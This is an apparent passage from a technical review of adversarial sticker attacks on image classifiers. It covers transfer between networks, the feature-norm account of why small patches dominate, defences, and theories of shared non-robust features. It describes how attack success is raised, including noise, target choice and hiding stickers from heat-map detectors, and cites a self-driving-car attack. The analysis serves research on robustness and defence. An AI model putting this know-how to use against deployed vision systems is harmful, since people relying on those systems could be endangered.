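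Pintor and colleagues also pasted in randomly generated stickers, to separate the effect of the optimised pattern from the effect of covering part of the picture. Random and optimised stickers cover the same area, so the difference in accuracy between them is due to the optimisation. The paper plots this comparison for its 127 networks but doesn't state an average drop, so the figures in this example are invented. If a network's accuracy is 70 percent without a sticker, 62 percent with a random one and 41 percent with an optimised one, then 8 points of the loss come from having any sticker in the picture and 21 come from the pattern.

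In their plots, networks that were more accurate without a sticker were also more accurate with a random one, and the relationship was close to a straight line. With optimised stickers, the networks were more scattered around the line. The adversarially trained networks lay above it, so they kept more of their accuracy than the trend predicted.

In Kumar and Agarwal's 2026 tests, stickers lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, by only 2.4 points, from 85.1 to 82.7 percent. ResNet-50 started at almost the same accuracy, 82.7 percent, and lost 22 points. The stickers hid the same amount of the picture from both networks, so missing content probably explains little of ResNet-50's loss. Convolutional networks like ResNet-50 might react more strongly to any foreign object, though, and only a test with a random sticker could rule that out.

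The sticker's position also matters. The plain grey rectangles in *PatchAttack* did so much damage to ResNet50 partly because the search could place them where they did the most harm. The ImageNet-Patch stickers were placed at random, but never right at the edge, and the main object in an ImageNet picture is often near the middle.

An experiment without such a baseline is hard to interpret, and *BB-Patch* is a good example. Kumar, Gupta and Buduru (2024), in *BB-Patch*, train a sticker without using the network's gradients. Their program makes small random changes to the sticker, records how the network's loss responds, and estimates from this which way to adjust the colours. They trained one sticker on each of three networks and tested it on all three. The attack was untargeted, and the table shows the networks' accuracy on ImageNet pictures:

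| | ResNet50 | VGG16 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sticker | 68.0% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Sticker trained on ResNet50 | 34.2% | 34.2% | 34.2% |
| Sticker trained on VGG16 | 35.9% | 35.9% | 35.2% |
| Sticker trained on MobileNet | 35.9% | 35.9% | 35.9% |

Kumar and colleagues got nine results that all lie within two points of each other, and they take this uniformity as evidence that the sticker works independently of the network's architecture. A sticker trained on VGG16 did as much damage to ResNet50 as to VGG16 itself. In ImageNet-Patch, by contrast, a single set of stickers left one unseen network with 41 percent accuracy and another with 54 percent.

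BB-Patch may exploit a weakness common to all three networks, or its stickers may be so large that any pattern would do similar damage. Either would explain the table, and we can't tell which is right because the paper has no random-sticker test and doesn't give the size of the ImageNet stickers. Its comparison with the 2017 method makes the second explanation more likely. Stickers made with that method, which uses gradients, unlike BB-Patch, left unseen networks with an average accuracy of 34.7 percent, against 35.2 percent for BB-Patch. Since the methods are so different, the similar results may be due to something the stickers have in common, and size is an obvious candidate.

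Testing a random sticker of the same size would show whether the training contributed to the drop in accuracy. If the random sticker also brought accuracy down to about 35 percent, the training would have contributed nothing. If accuracy stayed near 60 percent, the claim that the trained sticker fools other networks would be much stronger, though it would still cover errors of any kind, not just those that produce a chosen class. This check matters less for targeted success rates, because a random pattern very rarely makes a network output one particular class out of 1,000.

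### Stickers trained only on VGGs or only on ResNets

Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *TPatch*, report much higher targeted success rates on unseen networks, with a sticker slightly smaller than those in ImageNet-Patch (48 by 48 pixels, or 4.6 percent of a 224-pixel picture). Unusually, the sticker is meant to work only when the camera image is blurred. The target is a self-driving car whose camera has image stabilisation. The attacker plays a sound that disturbs the motion sensor, and the stabilisation then blurs the picture in a predictable way, which activates the sticker. For the tests on image classifiers, Zhu and colleagues pasted the stickers digitally and simulated the blur.

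They trained one sticker on VGG13, VGG16 and VGG19 and another on ResNet50, ResNet101 and ResNet152, then tested each on five unseen networks. An attempt counts as a success only if the sticker makes the network output the target class when the picture is blurred but not when it is sharp. The table shows some of their results beside those for the ImageNet-Patch stickers. In the second column, the figure for Inception v3 comes from Pintor and colleagues and the other three come from Kumar and Agarwal.

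| Attacked network | ImageNet-Patch stickers | Sticker trained on three VGGs | Sticker trained on three ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.0% | 42.7% | 91.8% (in training) |
| VGG16 | 11.7% | 96.0% (in training) | 51.8% |
| Inception v3 | 10.6% | 34.3% | 52.4% |
| MobileNet v2 | 4.5% | 32.8% | 45.6% |

The VGG sticker succeeded on an average of 38 percent of pictures across all five unseen networks, and the ResNet sticker on 46 percent. These rates are high for targeted transfer, given that each ensemble contained a single family of networks. Success rates also varied within a family. The ResNet sticker succeeded on 52 percent of pictures with VGG16 and VGG19 but on only 26 percent with VGG13, which has three fewer convolutional layers than VGG16. The VGG sticker succeeded on 49 percent with ResNet152 and 32 percent with ResNet101.

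It isn't clear why these stickers transferred so much better than the ones in ImageNet-Patch. The training networks were larger and more accurate, which may have helped. Zhu and colleagues also penalised abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels and varied the sticker's brightness, contrast and hue during training, which made it harder for the optimiser to rely on fine details that only one network responds to. Their transfer test used a single target class, whereas the ImageNet-Patch rates are averages over ten. Every success also required a blurred picture, in which the real object is harder to recognise. Any of these differences could matter, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

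### Transfer from a mixed ensemble to ResNet50

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used a more varied ensemble. They made their stickers with BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures. The optimiser adjusted BigGAN's internal values, rather than the pixels directly, until its output worked as a sticker. These stickers tend to contain recognisable things, such as coloured balls, whereas ordinary adversarial stickers have a noisy texture. Each sticker covered a sixteenth of the picture being classified.

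The black-box test used stickers trained on AlexNet, VGG19, Inception v3, DenseNet121, a vision transformer and two adversarially trained ResNet50s. The unseen network was an ordinary ResNet50. Its weights were not used in training, but two of the training networks shared its design, so this test has the same weakness as the one with VGG16 and VGG19. The weakness is smaller here because adversarial training, as the ImageNet-Patch results suggest, changes what a network responds to, so a shared design matters less.

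Many of the stickers failed, but a "sizable fraction" reached a mean confidence above 0.1, which means ResNet50 gave the target class an average probability of more than 10 percent. This is different from the success rate, because an average of 0.1 could come from a network that gives the target 100 percent for one picture in ten, or from one that gives it 10 percent every time and never ranks it first. An average of 0.1 is still a real effect. In a control from the same paper, Casper and colleagues pasted in natural photographs of the target class, and ResNet50's mean confidence was 0.0024, about a fortieth as much.

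The reported results are for the best five of 64 stickers, so they are a poor guide to what an attacker could expect. To pick those five, the attacker would have to try all 64 on the target network, and transfer attacks are meant for situations where that is impossible. The attacker could instead test the stickers on a spare network, but this would help only if stickers that transfer to the spare network also tend to transfer to the target.

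The optimisation also favoured stickers that looked like something other than the target class, so that people could learn from them which features mislead a network. A sticker trained only to transfer might transfer better.

### What raises and lowers the rate

Similarity between the networks seems to help, despite the exceptions. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, made nearly invisible stickers, each for a single picture and a carefully chosen position. They trained the stickers on ResNet-50, VGG16 and two transformers, then tested them on six other convolutional networks, counting any wrong label as a success. They report that transfer depended on how similar the training and test networks' architectures were and on the networks' relative size. The stickers cover 14 percent of the picture, but this affects the measurement less than usual because the optimisation starts from the picture's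 own pixels and leaves the object visible.

Dutta and Zhang also report black-box success rates of 89 to 97 percent, but in that experiment the program refined each sticker with up to 12,000 queries to the attacked network. The rates are untargeted, too. They apply to an attacker who can test stickers on the system, so they can't be compared with the 7 or 46 percent for a sticker that has to work at the first attempt.

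Traffic-sign stickers show a similar dependence on architecture. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes stickers that follow the edge of a sign and had success rates of up to 74 percent on networks other than the one used to make them. Stickers made with ResNet18, ResNet50 or MobileNet transferred well among those three networks but only to a limited extent to Gtsrb-CNN, which has a different structure. This pattern is more useful than the rates themselves, which aren't comparable with ImageNet rates because they count only stickers that had already fooled the network used to make them and because the networks classify traffic signs.

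A larger sticker should help too, although most of the evidence comes from white-box tests. When Zhu and colleagues varied the size of a "traffic light" sticker on ResNet50, very small stickers hardly ever worked, but the success rate was nearly 100 percent at 64 by 64 pixels, which is 8 percent of the area of a 224-by-224-pixel picture. Brown and colleagues point out that a universal, targeted sticker for an unseen network has to be much larger than an attack with an easier goal. They cite an experiment with attacks made separately for each picture, in which changing one pixel caused some error in most 32-by-32-pixel pictures.

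The choice of target class can matter more than any of this. Zhu and colleagues tried 20 classes relevant to driving. On Inception v3, with white-box access, the sticker for "traffic light" succeeded more than 99 percent of the time and the one for "trolleybus" 0.04 percent of the time. The same classes tended to be difficult on all their networks. An attacker who would accept any of several wrong answers can test beforehand which are easy and choose one of those. A rate measured for one class, such as the toaster, may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

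A recent experiment that used whole generated pictures instead of stickers suggests that attacks guided by a single network still transfer badly when they aim for a chosen class. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) had an image generator produce pictures of a given subject, such as a particular dog or teapot, while ResNet-50's gradients steered the generator towards a target class. ResNet-50 classified 93 percent of the pictures as the target. Other networks ranked the target among their top five classes for an average of only 2.2 percent.

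The average rose to between 34 and 55 percent, depending on the method, when the picture also contained a visible object of the target class. That increase is hard to count as a successful attack, because a network that lists "zebra" among its five best guesses for a picture with a zebra in the background is partly right. When Jiang and colleagues added an object of some other class, the average was 3 to 7 percent.

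The quality of the picture also has a large effect. Kumar and Agarwal added three kinds of artificial noise to the stickered pictures: Gaussian noise, which shifts every colour value by a random amount, shot noise, which imitates a shortage of light, and impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. The targeted success rate rose on every network they tested:

| Unseen network | Sticker only | Sticker and noise |
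|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 28–30% |
| VGG16 | 11.7% | 39–40% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.9% | 31–32% |
| Xception | 8.3% | 15–17% |
| MobileNet v2 | 4.5% | 24–31% |

Noise probably destroys the fine detail of the real object before it destroys the bold pattern of the sticker, so the sticker has more influence on the network's answer. The blur in TPatch may have had the same effect, which would partly explain its high rates. Kumar and Agarwal also found that accuracy fell sharply when they added noise. On ResNet-50, it fell from 61 percent with the sticker alone to between 12 and 20 percent with the sticker and noise. They give no accuracy for noise without a sticker, so it is unclear how much of the drop the sticker caused. The rise in targeted success is more informative, because there is no reason to expect noise alone to make a network answer "banana" or "sock". This rise suggests that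 tests on clean, sharp pictures underestimate how often the same stickers would fool a network using a cheap camera in poor light.

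## How can a small sticker outweigh the rest of the picture?

A sticker that covers 5 percent of a picture often leaves all of the object that the network should recognise visible. Brown and colleagues suggest that the sticker still determines the network's answer because it is much more salient to the network than any real object. An ImageNet photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn to pick out the most salient item.

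This suggestion fits their control test, in which a pasted photograph of a toaster rarely produced the answer "toaster". But "salient" is defined here only by its effect on the answer, so the suggestion is hard to test. In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) propose an explanation based on something measurable, the length of the feature vectors at the sticker's position. They argue that the sticker strongly affects only a limited area of the last feature map, but that averaging the map allows a few very long vectors to determine the result.

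### How far the sticker's influence reaches

A sticker's effect may not stay local. According to *PatchGuard*, by Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), each cell in ResNet-50's last feature map has a theoretical receptive field, the area of the input it depends on, of 483 by 483 pixels. That is more than twice as wide as a 224-pixel picture, so nearly every cell could respond to a sticker anywhere in the frame.

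In practice, most of that area has little influence. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) call the part that matters the effective receptive field. They measure a pixel's influence by how much the cell's value changes when the pixel changes slightly.

A one-dimensional example shows why a cell in a network is influenced most by the central pixels among those it depends on. Suppose each cell adds up three neighbouring values from the layer below. A cell in the second layer then depends on five pixels. Each outermost pixel reaches it by one path, the next pixel in by two, and the middle pixel by three, so their influences are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. For a cell in a third layer, the influences are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. As more layers are added, the pattern approaches a bell curve, as does the distribution of the total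 when many dice are rolled.

This curve widens slowly. For n layers of filters that are k pixels wide and have equal weights, its standard deviation is

√(n(k² − 1)/12)

With filters 3 pixels wide, 24 layers give a theoretical receptive field 49 pixels wide and a curve with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. With 96 layers, the field is 193 pixels wide and the standard deviation is 8 pixels. Quadrupling the depth makes the field about four times as wide but only doubles the width of the curve. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) compares the process to diffusion, in which each layer spreads a pixel's influence a little further over its neighbours.

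Real networks don't meet the conditions of the proof, which assumes that every layer has the same weights, or random weights with the same variance, and treats the non-linear steps as independent of everything else. Still, in tests on artificial networks, Luo and colleagues found that the width of the effective receptive field grew with depth to the power of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Skip connections make the field smaller, while layers that shrink the feature map make it larger. Training also enlarges it: in a ResNet with a theoretical field of 505 pixels, training on street scenes increased the effective diameter from about 100 pixels to about 150.

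Yu and colleagues measured an effective radius of 71 pixels for ResNet-50, which is small compared with 483 pixels but not compared with the picture. Each cell of the last feature map corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and a disc of that radius has the area of about 15 such squares. A small sticker therefore substantially affects roughly a third of the 49 cells.

### How a few long vectors decide the average

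ResNet-50 averages the 49 feature vectors and then multiplies the average by a weight vector for each class. Both steps are linear, so, as Xiang and colleagues point out, one can get the same result by computing class scores for each cell first and then averaging them. Nothing limits the size of each cell's scores. If 48 cells each add 1 point to "beagle" and the remaining cell adds 100 to "toaster", the prediction is "toaster".

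Yu and colleagues derive a condition for a successful attack from this. Let f̃ᵢⱼ be the feature vector in row i and column j for the clean picture, and f*ᵢⱼ the change that the sticker makes to it. For a map of h by w cells, the score of class y is

F(y) = (1/hw) Σᵢⱼ (f̃ᵢⱼ · w_y + f*ᵢⱼ · w_y) + b_y

where w_y is the weight vector of the class and b_y is a constant. To succeed, the target class ŷ must at least score higher than ỹ, the class that the network gave the clean picture. The derivation simplifies this condition in four steps:

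1. It ignores the constants, which are usually small compared with the scores.
2. It ignores f̃ᵢⱼ · w_ŷ, because a clean picture of a beagle contains almost no evidence for "toaster". This leaves Σ f*ᵢⱼ · (w_ŷ − w_ỹ) > Σ f̃ᵢⱼ · w_ỹ. The left side is the sticker's contribution, and the right side is the picture's evidence for its original class.
3. It rewrites each product as two lengths times the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It also assumes that the target's weight vector is no longer than the original class's, so the lengths of the weight vectors drop out.
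4. It gives the cosines their largest possible values. Clean vectors that point exactly along w_ỹ have a cosine of 1. If the two weight vectors are at right angles, the sticker's best direction lies halfway between w_ŷ and the opposite of w_ỹ. The cosines are then 0.707 and −0.707, and their difference is √2, or about 1.414.

The condition that remains contains only lengths:

√2 Σ ‖f*ᵢⱼ‖ > Σ ‖f̃ᵢⱼ‖

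Suppose that all 49 clean vectors have length 1. The right side is then 49, so the added vectors need a total length of more than 49/1.414, or about 34.6. How long each one must be depends on how many cells share the total:

| Cells that the sticker changes | Length needed per added vector |
|---|---|
| 49 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 34.6 |

A sticker that affects only four cells has to produce unusually long vectors. Even if the clean vector points the opposite way and cancels 1 unit, the resulting vector is at least 7.7 times as long as a normal one. A faint perturbation of the whole image doesn't need such long vectors because it can change all 49 cells slightly.

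A real sticker's influence fades with distance instead of stopping at a fixed set of cells, so Yu and colleagues weight the cells by the Gaussian curve. For ResNet-50 and a sticker covering 5 percent of the picture, they estimate that the longest added vector must be at least 2.2 times the average clean length. This agrees with the table's figure for 16 cells, which is about how many cells lie inside the effective radius.

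However, 2.2 isn't a strict lower bound, because assuming perfectly aligned clean vectors makes the attack as hard as possible, while assuming a perfectly aligned sticker makes it as easy as possible. If the clean vectors had a cosine of only 0.5 with their class's weights, all the lengths in the table would halve. The estimate is reasonable if both cosines fall short of their limits by a similar factor. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that networks generally don't reach either limit, and they rely on the estimate's agreement with their measurements. They also assume that the sticker has nearly the same effect in every picture, which is plausible only for a universal sticker.

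### Measurements in ResNet-50

For the measurements, they trained stickers on ResNet-50 with the LaVAN method and pasted them digitally at random positions in ImageNet pictures. In this white-box attack, stickers covering 5 percent of the picture reduced accuracy from 76.1 to 0.3 percent. For each picture, they divided the length of the longest added vector by the average length of the clean vectors. The ratio was above 2.2 in 99.2 percent of pictures. The change was largest at the sticker's centre and faded with distance roughly as predicted.

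The ratio also grew with depth. ResNet-50's 16 blocks form four stages, and these are the averages at the end of each:

| End of stage | Change at the sticker ÷ average clean length |
|---|---|
| First | 1.05 |
| Second | 1.80 |
| Third | 2.98 |
| Fourth (last feature map) | 3.39 |

After the first stage, the change caused by the sticker is only about as long as an ordinary feature vector, and other pasted objects might well cause a change of similar size. The sticker's change more than triples in relative size over the following stages. Some of this increase may come from how the change was measured, since Yu and colleagues used the average change at the sticker's centre, instead of the maximum, for the uneven early maps.

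The 99.2 percent is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a lower bound holds whenever the measured values are above it. Even a bound of 1 would have passed the test. An intervention provides better evidence. Limiting the length of the feature vectors, a defence that a later section covers, restored much of ResNet-50's accuracy, even against stickers trained on the modified network.

The theory also predicts that this limit should help less against long, narrow stickers, which spread their influence over more of the map. With the limit in place, accuracy was 58.3 percent for square stickers, 58.1 percent for stickers twice as wide as they were high, and 55.4 percent for stickers four times as wide. This matches the prediction, though the effect is small. Against stickers made for a single picture, accuracy was still 50.6 percent. The derivation assumes a universal sticker, so it doesn't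 cover this case, and Yu and colleagues say they can't yet explain why the limit still works.

Xiang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different attack. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet pictures on ResNet-50, again in a digital white-box test, with stickers that covered 3 percent of the picture. Each sticker was made for one picture and could succeed by causing any misclassification. The class with the highest local score was wrong in 59.9 percent of cells without the sticker and 84.4 percent with it. The difference corresponds to 12 of the 49 cells, although the sticker covers the area of only one and a half. The local scores for the wrong class were often extremely high, as the theory would predict.

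Most cells favour a wrong class even without a sticker, yet ResNet-50 labels about three quarters of ImageNet pictures correctly. A minority of cells with high scores must therefore often determine the right answer. This is useful when an object fills only part of the frame, because the background would otherwise outweigh it. It also lets us define an item's salience more precisely, as the property of producing long feature vectors that point along the weights of some class.

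Two more recent papers report similar effects. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) counts how many cells of a ResNet-50 feature map come within a given fraction of the map's maximum. Across 3,334 ImageNet pictures, the counts followed clearly different curves with and without stickers. The paper uses such differences in the first convolutional layer to detect attacks. But it doesn't compare the stickers with random patterns, so the contrast between the sticker and its surroundings could explain part of the difference.

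The other paper, *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026), maps the squared length of each feature vector in a network that recognises faces. In the examples, nearly all of the activation lies on the sticker. But squaring exaggerates the contrast, so a vector 3.4 times as long as its neighbours appears more than 11 times as strong.

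### Does it matter where the sticker lands?

Averaging gives every cell the same weight, so a sticker should add about as much to the target's score in a corner as in the middle. But position does affect how often a sticker causes errors of any kind. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) pasted the ImageNet-Patch stickers into pictures that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. This network had not been used to make the stickers. The "plate" sticker caused errors in 39 percent of the pictures when placed at random and in 46 percent when it covered the main object.

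The formula can account for this, but the simplified example doesn't show why, because it gives all clean vectors the same length and direction. In a real picture, much of the evidence for "beagle" may come from a few cells. A sticker over those cells removes that evidence and adds its own.

Kimhi and colleagues also looked for the worst position for a sticker in each picture. The "plate" sticker caused an error in at least one position in 84 percent of pictures. When they shrank it to 10 by 10 pixels, or 0.2 percent of the picture, it still did so in 69 percent. The small version probably doesn't dominate the average in most of these cases. There are thousands of positions to try, and in one of them the sticker may simply cover a detail the classifier needs.

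### VGG, which doesn't average its last feature map

VGG is a good test of whether long vectors matter without global average pooling, because its first fully connected layer weights each cell separately. A very long vector should still have a large effect on that layer, but so could a vector of normal length if the weights at its position were high. High weights at one position can't easily explain the effect of a universal sticker, which has to work in many positions, so long vectors seem likely in VGG too.

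Yu and colleagues didn't test this. Their ImageNet experiments covered ResNet-50, Inception v3 and MobileNet v2, all of which average the last map. The group continued the work in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (2025), and the ImageNet code in its repository, *FNS*, supports the same three networks.

The evidence on VGG comes mostly from heat maps made with Grad-CAM. To compute the heat map for a class, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all cells in each channel. It then multiplies each cell's channel values by these averages, adds up the products and sets negative totals to zero. In a network like ResNet-50, the result is proportional to the cell's local score for the class wherever that score is positive. In VGG, it is only an approximation, because averaging the gradients discards differences between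 positions.

*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) applied Grad-CAM to a version of VGG19. The researchers placed a sticker covering 8.2 percent of the picture in the top left corner and optimised it separately for each picture. The sticker made the network choose the target class in 99.98 percent of pictures, and 76 percent of the heat for that class fell on the sticker, as one would expect if a few long vectors were responsible.

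They then added a penalty for heat at the sticker's position. The new stickers accounted for only 6.8 percent of the heat, less than their share of the area. They still made VGG19 predict the target class in 78 percent of pictures, so a sticker can evidently fool this model without producing a hot spot.

The same thing happened on two networks that do average their last feature map:

| Network | Heat on ordinary sticker | Success | Heat on hidden sticker | Success |
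|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 76.3% | 99.98% | 6.8% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 100% | 8.2% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 99.9% | 5.3% | 93.6% |

The results for ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 are more of a problem for the theory, because the heat in those networks directly reflects the local scores. The hidden stickers may have moved the evidence into neighbouring cells. A sticker affects cells beyond its outline, but Subramanya and colleagues counted only the heat inside the outline. A hidden sticker could also work partly by lowering the score of the original class, which a heat map for the target class wouldn't show. Measuring the feature vectors could distinguish these explanations, but the experiment recorded only heat.

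Subramanya and colleagues trained a universal sticker for each of 20 classes on a network based on VGG19. Fifteen of the ordinary stickers attracted more than half of the heat in Grad-CAM's heat maps. But the "bus" sticker attracted none and still succeeded in 92.6 percent of pictures, and the "plant" sticker attracted 1.1 percent and succeeded in 98.7 percent. Neither was optimised to avoid the heat map. The sticker was the only change to the picture, so it must have caused the new answer even when Grad-CAM showed no heat there. Low heat therefore doesn't prove that feature vectors are short, and the question of their length remains open for VGG.

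*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) describes a system that uses heat maps to find suspicious regions, tested on networks including VGG16. It reports that a universal sticker that draws little enough heat to escape detection no longer works on most new pictures. Yet the hidden universal stickers of Subramanya and colleagues attracted less than 4 percent of the heat, and 17 of the 20 succeeded in more than 93 percent of pictures. Subramanya's network had only 20 classes to choose from, compared with 1,000 for an ImageNet classifier, and the sticker's position was fixed during training. Either difference could have made the stickers easier to hide.

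### Networks that respond only to small areas

The theory also predicts that a sticker will affect fewer cells in a network with very small receptive fields, so it would have to produce longer vectors in those cells. The attack should still be possible as long as the network averages its last map, because averaging puts no limit on a vector's length.

BagNet is suitable for testing this because each of its final cells depends only on the pixels inside a small square of the picture. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built it as a variant of ResNet-50 in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, BagNet's top five answers included the correct class for 87.6 percent of ImageNet pictures. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels, it performed about as well as AlexNet.

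Xiang and colleagues give a formula for the number of cells that a sticker can reach in each direction:

⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

Here p is the sticker's width, r is the width of the receptive field, s is the distance between neighbouring fields, and the brackets mean rounding up. The last feature map of the 17-pixel BagNet has 26 by 26 cells, with fields 8 pixels apart. A sticker 50 pixels wide can therefore reach at most 9 cells in each direction, or 81 of the 676. Under the same idealised assumptions as before, the added vectors must be 676/(1.414 × 81), or about 5.9, times as long as the clean ones, compared with an estimate of 2.2 times for ResNet-50.

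The figure of 5.9 remains a prediction, because Xiang and colleagues measured large local scores in ResNet-50. Their analysis supports the second half of the prediction. They calculated how many pictures BagNet would label correctly whatever the sticker looked like, using stickers that covered 2 percent of the picture and ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. The result was zero when the network simply added up the local scores, and 86.7 percent when it first removed the area with the highest scores. Small receptive fields therefore guarantee nothing by themselves, although some stickers may still fail.

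They also tested capping each local score at 5 on clean ImageNette pictures. ResNet-50's accuracy barely changed, going from 99.5 to 99.0 percent, but the 17-pixel BagNet fell from 95.5 to 87.9 percent and a 9-pixel version fell from 92.5 to 73.8 percent. When each cell covers such a small area, few cells contain enough of the object to identify it, so those few need high scores to outweigh all the others. A strict cap would weaken stickers, but it would also remove evidence the BagNets need to recognise ordinary objects.

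## Why do differently built networks fall for the same sticker?

A sticker can dominate one network by producing a few very long feature vectors, but this doesn't explain why the same pattern also produces vectors pointing towards "toaster" in another network. Every network starts training from random weights, so channel 300 of ResNet50's last feature map doesn't correspond to channel 300 of Inception v3's. Yet some stickers cause both networks to make the same wrong classification.

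There are three main explanations, and more than one can be true. The networks may share a vulnerability because they are all stacks of small convolutional filters. They may have learned similar things because they trained on the same pictures with the same labels. Or the sticker may contain something characteristic of toasters, which any network able to recognise a toaster responds to. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) includes a history of an older idea, that a perturbation transfers because it lines up with the network's weight vector, and reports that this did not hold for ImageNet networks.

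The experiments designed to separate these explanations all used perturbations of the whole image instead of stickers. Most of these perturbations were faint and computed for one picture at a time, so the results are only indirect evidence about stickers.

### Does the sticker simply show the target?

The 2017 test with an ordinary toaster photograph showed that a picture of the target object is not enough, but textures typical of the target class can work well. In PatchAttack, these textures forced that class far more reliably than plain coloured rectangles did. A network evidently responds to some features of a class even when the whole object is absent, and an optimiser could concentrate those features in a small space. But PatchAttack searched for each textured square by querying the attacked network, so its success doesn't show that different networks respond to the same features.

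### Features that predict the label but look like noise

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks do share such features, and that people can't see many of them. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

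E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst change δ that the attacker may make, where Δ is the set of allowed changes:

E[ min_{δ∈Δ} y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.5. If the attacker can lower it by 0.2, the average is 0.3 and the feature still points to the right class. If the attacker can lower it by 0.8, the average is −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a network for using either kind of feature, because training only measures how well the network predicts labels on unaltered pictures.

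To test whether non-robust features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they perturbed a picture of a dog faintly until an ordinary classifier output "cat", then labelled it "cat". They altered and relabelled the whole training set this way, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on unaltered pictures with correct labels. In one version, they chose each target class at random. In the other, the original class determined the target, so every dog became a "cat".

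| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would be 10 percent accurate. The last row is the most convincing because a network that had learned the visible shapes in that training set would call real dogs "cat" and get almost everything wrong. The actual network reached 43.7 percent, so it must have learned what cats look like from the faint perturbations on pictures of other things. The random version is easier to question, since a small part of its accuracy can come from visible features that leak into the perturbations.

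If the training pictures contain faint patterns that predict the label, two networks trained on them will probably both learn some of those patterns, and a perturbation that imitates the patterns will fool both. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation with five architectures. They trained a network of each architecture on the fixed-target set, whose perturbations came from ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on ordinary pictures. They also measured how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. The architectures that learned more from the perturbations, as shown by higher accuracy, were also fooled more often.

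Five architectures are a small sample, and the result doesn't rule out architecture as a cause. A network built like ResNet-50 might learn ResNet-50's patterns more easily because of that similarity. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that some adversarial examples work differently. They cite perturbations that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer between networks. A new network couldn't learn to classify ordinary pictures from these perturbations, which presumably exploit the peculiarities of one network.

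Whether a feature counts as robust depends on Δ, the set of allowed perturbations. A chrome edge is a robust feature of toasters if Δ contains only faint perturbations, because none of them can add a visible chrome edge to a photo of a beagle. Many such features are not robust to a sticker, which can have a chrome edge printed on it. A sticker can therefore use visible features as well as invisible ones. If networks share both kinds, a sticker's maker has more features to exploit than the maker of a faint perturbation, but only within the area the sticker covers.

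### Real features or shortcuts?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether non-robust features should be called useful. Ilyas and colleagues had tested these features only in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled pictures. Li and colleagues also tested them with three ways of learning without labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to represent two altered versions of a picture similarly; in masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture; and in diffusion training, it learns to remove noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's representations to see how well these separated the classes.

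Li and colleagues trained networks on pictures containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, both extracted from supervised networks, and divided the resulting accuracy by what the same method achieved with ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning kept 79 percent of its normal accuracy with robust features and 43 percent with non-robust ones. The worst of the four methods kept only 31 percent with non-robust features. The supervised test of Ilyas and colleagues shows little difference, with 85 percent for robust features and 82 percent for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

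In their transfer test, which fits this conclusion, the training method mattered much more than the architecture. Adversarial examples transferred well among ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception v3 when all three were trained with labels, but poorly between a ResNet-50 trained with labels and one trained by contrastive learning.

The two papers disagree about whether the features are real, but that matters little for the sticker experiments, because nearly all the networks in them learned from labelled ImageNet pictures, and both accounts predict that such networks share weaknesses. The accounts differ on how well the same sticker would work on a network trained without labels. If the features are shortcuts of supervised training, the sticker should often fail on that network, even if it has the same architecture as one the sticker fools.

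A newer explanation is based on superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has channels, so the features have to overlap. An attacker could then raise the score for "toaster" by weakly activating many features that overlap with it, even if none of those features is evidence of a toaster. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and ResNet18 that suggest superposition is one cause of adversarial examples. The evidence for real networks is incomplete because nobody can directly control how much superposition they contain.

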